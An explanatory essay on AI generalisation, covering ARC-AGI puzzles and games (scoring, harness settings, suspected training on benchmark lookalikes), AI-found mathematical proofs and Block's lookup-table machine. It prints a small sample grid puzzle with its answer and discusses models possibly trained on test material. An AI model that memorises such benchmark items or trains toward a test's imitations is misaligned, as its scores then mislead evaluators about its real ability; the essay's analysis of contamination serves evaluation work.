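Base-9 sums, shuffled alphabets and Oliver's kiwis have all appeared in widely read papers, so a new model that does as well on these altered problems as on the originals may do so only because the altered versions have become familiar too. To rule this out, researchers have to keep changing the problems or start with tasks that have no familiar version.

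## What have tests built from unseen tasks shown?

The best-known tests built from unseen tasks are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet first published in 2019. The designers write tasks that people can solve but models can't yet. The ARC Prize Foundation has since released two harder versions, each after AI systems began to do well on the one before.

### Finding a rule from a few examples

A puzzle in versions 1 and 2 shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. Each grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. A hidden rule, unique to that puzzle, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right within two attempts.

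Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell, a dot is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R·· / ··· / ·B· | ··· / ··· / RB· |
| Second example | ··B / ·R· / ··· | ··· / ··· / ·RB |
| Test | ·B· / ·R· / ··· | ? |

Both examples fit the rule that colored cells fall straight down. The first would also fit a rule that red moves to the bottom-left corner, but in the second, red lands in the middle of the bottom row. In the test grid, blue is directly above red, and neither example has two colored cells in the same column. Someone who assumes that solid objects can't pass through each other will leave blue resting on red, so the answer is ··· / ·B· / ·R·. Chollet intended the puzzles to require only Core Knowledge, such as this assumption about objects.

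Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that two people who tried the private puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%. People took about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2, where puzzles more often require several rules at once.

### From GPT-3 to near-perfect scores

GPT-3 solved none of the version 1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, solved only about 5% in 2024. An older method, a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations, won a 2020 contest with about 20%. In the 2024 contest, test-time training on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%.

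In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. According to ARC Prize, five years of larger models and more training data had barely raised the score, but models that reason before they answer raised it within months. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on its latest version, attributes the earlier failures to the limits of pretraining, which it says only lets a model retrieve and blend patterns from its data. Models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. ARC Prize (2025) described late 2024 as the moment when AI moved "beyond pure memorization".

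The scores are good evidence that computation during the test helps, but weaker evidence that o3 succeeded through reasoning alone, because OpenAI had also trained it on the public version 1 puzzles. Chollet and Knoop's report also describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes and gives one answer. It solved 20% of a version 1 set. CompressARC has almost no breadth, but it does adapt, since it has never seen any other puzzle.

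A larger specialized model did far better. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million weights that researchers trained from scratch using only ARC data. It solved about 76% of a public version 1 set, close to o3's lower score on private puzzles, after about four hours on one chip. A model can therefore score high on version 1 without being able to do anything else.

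The same network solved only about 17% of version 2, which ARC Prize had released in March 2025. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 3% on it. The best entry in that year's contest reached 24%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with a harness from the company Poetiq that had it revise its answers repeatedly, at a cost of $31 per puzzle instead of 81 cents. (A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and passes on its actions.)

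Version 2 stayed difficult for little more than a year. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams in that year's contest passed 85% on private version 2 puzzles using open-source systems that run offline, with a best score of 91.25%.

### How generated puzzles can cover a test

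ARC Prize kept its test puzzles private so that nobody could train a model on them. But a developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process millions of times.

Suppose every puzzle applied three rules in order, each from a list of 100, such as "reflect the grid" or "remove the largest object". There would be 100³, or one million, combinations. One million randomly generated puzzles would include about 63% of the combinations, and five million would include more than 99%. A model trained on those five million would almost certainly have practiced the combination used in a private puzzle, however carefully a designer wrote it. Real puzzles don't draw on a fixed list of rules, so coverage would be less complete, but the private puzzles resembled the public ones closely enough for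 the method to work.

Chollet and Knoop's report presents evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think had trained on ARC material. ARC's data files store colors as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested the model, the prompt didn't name the test or give this color code, yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The material could have been ordinary web pages and public code, so the color code doesn't show that Google generated lookalike puzzles to train the model. Chollet and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the training was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

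A model that practices on millions of puzzles may learn a general method rather than millions of separate skills. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, models switched to a general method once they had practiced enough tasks. A language model may likewise have learned a good general method for grid puzzles. That would be a real ability, but testing the model on more grid puzzles can't show how well it would do on a kind of task it has never practiced.

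### Games without instructions

For version 3, which came out in March 2026, the designers replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. In the prompt, models are told only that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win. Players therefore have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

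The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, while later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and pictures of real things such as keys, which had made the platform game of Dubey and colleagues so easy for people. They also required that a program making a million random moves not beat any level after the first.

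Version 2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. In version 3, only 25 games are public. Another 55 form a semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 more form a fully private set for its contest. The private games are harder and have many mechanics that the public ones lack, so practice on imitations of the public games should help less.

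### Scoring by squared efficiency

A model can eventually win some games by trying everything, so the score depends on how many actions it needs. If h is the number of actions that a typical successful person takes on a level and a is the number that the model takes, the level score is

(h / a)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the count. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. A model that needs fewer actions than the person gets a small bonus on that level, but this can't make up for levels it didn't finish.

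Suppose a model finishes the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck.

| Level | Person's actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 11% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 to 6 | | Not finished | 0% | 15 | 0 |

The points add up to 1.83 out of 21, so the model scores 8.7% on a game in which it finished half the levels. Without the squaring, it would score 14.3%.

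An online commenter, momom2, called the comparison with people "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen a measure that guaranteed the result it wanted. The squaring does lower slow players' scores, but it can't explain the scores at launch. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human figure for a level. Any level it finishes therefore earns at least (1/5)², or 4%, so a model that finished every level would score at least 4% overall.

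No model came close. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put people at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%. The revised paper of April 2026 lists these scores:

- Claude Opus 4.6: 0.50%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 0.40%
- GPT-5.4: 0.20%
- Grok 4.20: 0.10%

The same four models originally scored 0.25%, 0.37%, 0.26% and 0%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize made the human figure easier to match between the original and revised scores. The revised scores imply that the levels Opus 4.6 finished carried at most an eighth of the total weight, so it lost most of its points on levels it never finished.

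### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games played by the two models, both from the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Most often, they failed because they noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan.

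Another failure came from the training data. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others, then wasted moves testing the familiar games' rules. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks. Misleading resemblances to old games can slow people down too. Dubey and colleagues saw players head straight for a princess who had nothing to do with the reward.

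Sometimes a model completed a level while misunderstanding the game's rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them into place, but the model kept clicking on the targets. A test with only one level would have missed this mistake.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often described the right idea and then moved on to others. ARC Prize attributed GPT-5.5's behavior to a weakness in how it formed theories, but OpenAI later found another possible cause in the harness.

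### A model that forgets its own thoughts

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its earlier moves and short notes about them, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record held at most about the last 43 screens.

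OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep Sol's reasoning between actions and the other to summarize old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. Some evidence supported its suspicion of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one around a few public games, and with it Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness may contain its builders' own ideas about how to win, in which case the score partly reflects those ideas rather than the model's ability.

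The settings that OpenAI changed give the model no information about the games. A person playing the same games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so removing this memory from a model is a strange way to compare it with people, even if it is removed from every company's model.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both ways. Its standard harness now carried forward whatever notes the model chose to keep. A second one, called the provider adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and summarized long conversations. These are the scores on the semi-private games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

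| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference in the standard harness, except that Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its replies, which the standard harness can keep. The 96.7% score also complicates ARC Prize's account of test-time reasoning, because Astra got it with reasoning turned off, although it could still learn from the result of each move over a long game.

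The recorded games show Astra working out rules. It kept notes in its own compact shorthand on the positions of objects, what each control did and which steps came next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records where the player is and that it is carrying nothing. In separate tests where it could also run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra thus built a working model of the game from local effects, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do.

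Astra also needed less experience than people to learn the games. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

The run that scored 99.9% was expensive compared with human testers. It cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

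### Which score counts?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large rise. TNW also argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model.

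The adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, so that last point is less damaging than it sounds. The rise is also large when both models keep their reasoning. Under that condition, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. The adapter score better reflects what Astra can do in practice and is fairer to compare with human play. The standard score is more useful for judging how well a model can manage with only the notes it chooses to write, and it allows comparison across companies. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

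Purpose-built harnesses raise a different problem, because people do part of the work of adapting to the games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a contest team, won the version 3 contest in December 2026 with 72.56% on the fully private games. ARC Prize describes an earlier entry by the team, which used a small open model that turned each screen into Python variables and played by writing and running code. So preparation for this style of game can carry over to games that the harness's designers haven't seen, more than the Duke results suggested. The system does adapt, but people helped it by choosing a good way to represent the games.

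### What the human baseline represents

"Humans score 100%" means that each game had at least two players who finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. The per-game results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% under ARC Prize's formula.

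About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. A game that one person in ten could finish would still have a 26% chance of being kept, so the selection may have included some games that most people can't finish. But the testers may have been able to finish more games than they did. They had 90 minutes for as many games as they liked and earned only $5 for each success. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, which suggests that many people gave up and moved on.

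The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished that level. It excludes everyone who got stuck, so it is a higher standard than the average tester's play. At launch the standard was even higher because the baseline was the second-best player's result. ARC Prize changed this because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. Astra beats the current baseline on 96% of levels, which means it uses fewer actions on them than a typical successful player. It also finishes nearly all of the games, while the testers as a group finished fewer than half of the public ones.

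Counting actions measures only the experience that a player gets during the game. The score doesn't adjust for what people have learned over their lives or what a model has learned in training. Chollet's 2019 formula did adjust for prior knowledge, but researchers can't calculate that part for a model whose training data is secret. To limit how much prior knowledge helps, the games have to be unlike anything in the model's training data, and only the model's developer knows whether they are.

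### Two models that look alike until the games begin

By November 2026, the leading models of three companies scored above 97% on version 3. Others did well on the puzzles and badly on the games. These are some of the scores from the foundation's results table:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Harness for version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% | Provider adapter |
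| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% | Not stated |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% | Standard |

The table on the foundation's website has no column showing which harness produced each score. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used the adapter. The scores for Opus 5 and Sol date from July, before ARC Prize began publishing adapter scores. For the other models, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says only that a score may come from either harness.

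Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, are 2 points apart on version 2 and 70 points apart on version 3. A difference in harness could explain part of the version 3 gap, but probably not most of it. OpenAI's settings roughly tripled Sol's score, and the largest proportional gain in Astra's table, at low effort, was 5.6-fold. Even a 5.6-fold gain would raise Inkling 2 Small's score to only about 14%.

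High coverage is a natural explanation for scores like those of Inkling 2 Small. Developers have had the public version 2 puzzles since March 2025, long enough to generate imitations, and a model trained on enough of them could do well without being good at learning anything else. But the games also require keeping track of what happened over hundreds of moves, and a small model might fail at that even in a familiar game. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5 new grid puzzles that differ from the public ones as much as the private games do. If Inkling 2 Small did much worse than Sonnet 5.5, coverage would be the likelier cause of its version 2 score.

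The results for Opus 5 and Sol make it harder to treat version 2 as a measure of adaptation. Sol scored slightly higher on the version 2 puzzles, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on the games. The contrast is wider at the effort setting that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) used for the games, where Opus 5 scored only 88.3% on version 2. Anthropic gave no reason for its model's success, but The Decoder suggested that targeted training data and reinforcement learning might be responsible.

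The same suspicion applies to every high score on version 3. Astra came out more than five months after the games did, so a developer would have had time to train a model on generated games. Outsiders can't look for signs of this in the private results because ARC Prize publishes them only as totals, as Stanford's page on *ARC-AGI-3* points out. Still, Astra could not have learned from other games what a particular key did in a private game or what counted as winning. It had to find that out by playing, and it did so in fewer moves than most people who succeeded. This is good evidence that Astra can adapt to new small, turn-based grid games, but little evidence of how it would handle tasks that take weeks or have no clear goal.

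### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

Before any model did well on version 3, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported in the spring. ARC Prize describes Astra as a major advance, but it had said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that in September. Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

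Its reason is that the games are a small, well-defined part of what people can learn. Their rules are fixed, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Every level has a definite end, which players can reach using a few keys and clicks. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with colleagues who change their minds and goals that nobody has fully worked out. A perfect score on 55 such games covers very little of the range of human skills that ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires.

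Chollet says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, a failed attempt to write a fourth version of ARC-AGI would be better evidence of AGI than a perfect score on the third. The standard is awkward to apply, because a designer who runs out of ideas may simply lack imagination, but it protects against mistaking practice on one style of test for AGI.

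ARC Prize is considering how its next test could measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and open-ended innovation. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be hard to compare with the first three ARC-AGI tests. Ordinary people could solve the puzzles and many of the games in minutes, but few ever produce an important invention. A judge would also have to decide whether a new idea is good without a stored answer to check it against.

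## Do new mathematical proofs show ability beyond the training data?

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data. Open problems in mathematics are therefore a clean test of whether a model can do more than recall answers. Private ARC games are a less clean test because they may resemble games that a developer generated for practice. Proofs written in the programming language Lean are also easy to check, because they are so detailed that a computer can verify every step. People only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant.

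This test has limits because a solution may sit unnoticed in an old paper, and the methods may be in the training data even when the answer isn't. A model may also have had access to unpublished work. *Slopocalypse*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, raises this possibility about OpenAI's proofs without settling it. After OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem on fluid flow, critics said the solution relied more on earlier research than the company had suggested, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

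### Many pairs of points at the same distance

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. If neighboring grid points are instead 1/5 of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far from the edge then has 12 partners, so a large grid has about 6n pairs.

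Erdős chose a spacing with many such coincidences and reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward 0 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

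*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains what the model did. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebra offers many richer number systems, each with a "degree", which is 2 for Erdős's system. The obvious generalization is to choose one richer system and take more and more points from it. Sawin, a co-author, shows that this gives essentially Erdős's result for any choice of system, so this approach gives no reason to think the choice matters.

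The model instead limited the size of the points and let the degree grow. A system of high degree behaves like a grid spread over many planes. The proof uses steps that have length one in every plane, so they keep that length when the grid is flattened onto a single plane.

Most parts of the proof already existed. Number theorists had shown that suitable systems exist, others had used them to design error-correcting codes, and the counting argument resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new step was to let the degree grow in this problem. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked briefly for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but he considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

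The model produced this argument in one attempt when OpenAI tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. People then used an AI tool to improve the write-up, and they checked and simplified the proof. A week later, mathematicians adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

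### A short formula nobody had found

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant describes how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever a map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo it.

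SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* recounts that mathematicians had offered many proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, all with errors. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The formula fits in one social media post. Anyone with algebra software can confirm that its Jacobian determinant is constant and that it sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the formula is extremely quick to check, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

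The human contribution was small but important. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who checked the formula in a second proof language in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The work took a weekend, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). In the same article, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney says the formula showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem the wrong way. The two-dimensional case remains open.

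### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula tied to the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all of these, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line where the real part, one of a point's two coordinates, is 1/2. The further the zeros are from this line, the more the number of primes up to a given value can differ from the predicted number.

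In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer explain in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that this limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). The full Riemann hypothesis would lower the limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, below which there are about 279 trillion primes, the two limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million, ignoring smaller factors.

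On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with an unreleased version of Claude. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that the organizations behind Lean and its main library announced a day later that they had "full confidence" in it. A shorter version has 76,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

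People contributed more to this proof than to the unit distance result, because Alpöge worked on it with the model. Globes reports him saying that the model repeatedly got ahead of him. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, believes that nobody fully understands the proof yet. The theorem is certainly true, but it's too early to say how much of the proof consists of new ideas and how much of known ideas applied on an enormous scale.

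### Counting the solved problems

Three famous results could be lucky exceptions. To see how common such successes are, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

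Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share is similar in OpenAI's October release, where Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among 372 problems, or 21%. A popular explanation of the early successes, that AI finds counterexamples by trying many things and getting lucky, therefore can't account for most of these results. After the unit distance result, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he was relieved to learn it was a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer finding one that way.

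OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the 372 problems. By October 10 it had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, so the total may change. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs.

### Are these only new combinations of old methods?

Even if the answers are new, one could argue that the models only recombine known methods. The unit distance proof fits this description fairly well, but so do many human proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. He found one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

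Choosing the right combination of techniques is also most of the work in a proof. Suppose a proof needs five techniques in the right order, out of 1,000 in the literature. There are 1,000⁵, or a million billion, possible sequences. A computer testing a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all, and in reality a single attempt can take hours. A model that finds the right sequence in an afternoon must be good at judging which sequences are promising.

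"Recombination" also needs a limit, because every proof is a sequence of known logical steps. Gowers suggests setting one by measuring a proof's difficulty as roughly 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. A patient expert could try all 1,024 possibilities for ten bits of hints, but 40 bits give about a trillion, which is too many to try.

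Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof was fairly easy by this measure. An expert might need little more than the hint "look for a counterexample", a suggestion to generalize the old grid, and the idea of letting the degree grow. He suspected that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture needed many more hints, because it used several surprising ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, believes that a group like theirs could have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one.

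The later results are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's October proof about the zeros of the zeta function is 199 pages long. According to Leech and colleagues, it proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers that lack certain factors, although the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, computer scientist Amnon Shashua says that Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture, which is about the limits of computation, used tools that would never have occurred to a human mathematician. These are expert impressions, and nobody has measured how many hints such proofs would take.

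Another sign of a new idea is that other people can use it elsewhere, as they did with the unit distance technique within a week. Other AI results have given mathematicians less to build on. Williamson mentions an enormous advance on Hadamard matrices (special grids of 1s and −1s) that came with no indication of how the model achieved it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, but they would first have to understand those ideas.

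### Is mathematics an unusually easy case?

A different objection is that the proofs, though original, do not show general ability. *ARC-AGI-3*, the April 2026 paper on the games without instructions, says that reasoning models can automate a field provided that they already have enough knowledge of it and that it offers exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions, because mathematicians have put a vast number of papers online for free and a proof checker can mark a proof without a human judge.

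The mathematical results since then fit this claim, but they show that the two conditions allow far more than the paper suggested. The paper described reasoning models as having "limited ability to cover novel domains" and being tied to task-specific training. Yet OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance proof as general-purpose rather than trained specifically for mathematics, and the October results cover most areas of the subject. Exact feedback may also matter more in training than afterwards, since the model produced the unit distance proof in a single attempt and people checked it only after it was finished.

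The paper says that people's reasoning, unlike that of models, does not depend on knowledge of a field. That is doubtful for research mathematics. In the unit distance problem, knowledge limited people at least as much as it limited the model. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains that a person could have found the counterexample only by knowing the relevant number theory, and that few people who worked on the problem knew it.

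Physics should be a better test because physicists need experiments to choose between some theories. Defector reports mixed results there, including an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is only weak evidence for the objection, since human physicists have failed at the same problem for decades. A fairer comparison would use questions that physicists typically answer within a year or two.

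### Who chose the problems?

People posed all three famous problems, and Alpöge helped guide the work on the last one. If the model's success depended on a mathematician's suggestions, the proof is partly evidence of the mathematician's ability.

This objection has weakened since the spring. According to thezvi, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems in the run that led to the October papers, and most of the solutions came from a single prompt and an average of about three hours of computing. The prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was open, which may have made the model persist longer but gave no hint about the method. The zeta function result did not follow the usual procedure.

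Selective publication is still a problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that the model solved about 9% of the problems and that OpenAI has not released data on which ones it failed to solve. This makes it hard to predict how the model would do on the next problem, but the successes are still real, because a lucky guess can't produce a long, correct proof. Tests with a fixed list of problems show failures as well as successes. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model in a June 2026 test solved six or seven of ten research-level problems.

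A well-chosen question helps a model a lot, even without hints about the method. Generations of mathematicians have sorted the interesting conjectures from the dull ones, and a model that works through their list benefits from that judgment. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, an essay by a mathematician, gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. Its inventors first had to ask whether that was possible, and the essay argues that current models would not have come up with the question. None of the results described here shows a model choosing an important new question for itself.

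### Training a model only on old text

Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has proposed a stricter test, in which developers would train a model only on text up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Open problems already resemble this test, since their solutions always come later than the training data. But the historical version could also test whether a model can invent a new concept in a field where no proof checker exists. Researchers could repeat it with hundreds of past discoveries and count the failures.

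The test is difficult to run fairly. The people who write the prompts know the answer and could give away the main idea, for example by asking for a theory in which matter curves space. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can let later knowledge into the training data. There is also far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a model might fail only because it was too weak to do any kind of physics.

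Early results with such models are modest. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained one called talkie on English text from before 1931, then showed it examples of programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years later. It managed only very simple programs, mostly small changes to the examples. In one case, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. The model adapted to something absent from its training, but this task was far simpler than developing general relativity.

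A later cutoff would allow much more training data. For instance, developers could train a model on text up to 2009 and ask it to prove the Erdős conjecture that Guth and Katz settled the following year. If Gowers is right that finding their proof requires a long set of hints, a model that found it would have done something harder than the unit distance disproof. Mathematicians could also compare the model's approach with the human one.

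## Is a wide enough collection of skills the same as general intelligence?

If a model already had every skill anyone asked of it, its ability to learn new ones might not seem to matter. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined an extreme case of this, a machine with a stored reply for every conversation a person could type in an hour.

### A reply for every conversation

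The number of such conversations is finite, because a person can type only a limited amount in an hour. In the story, a team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

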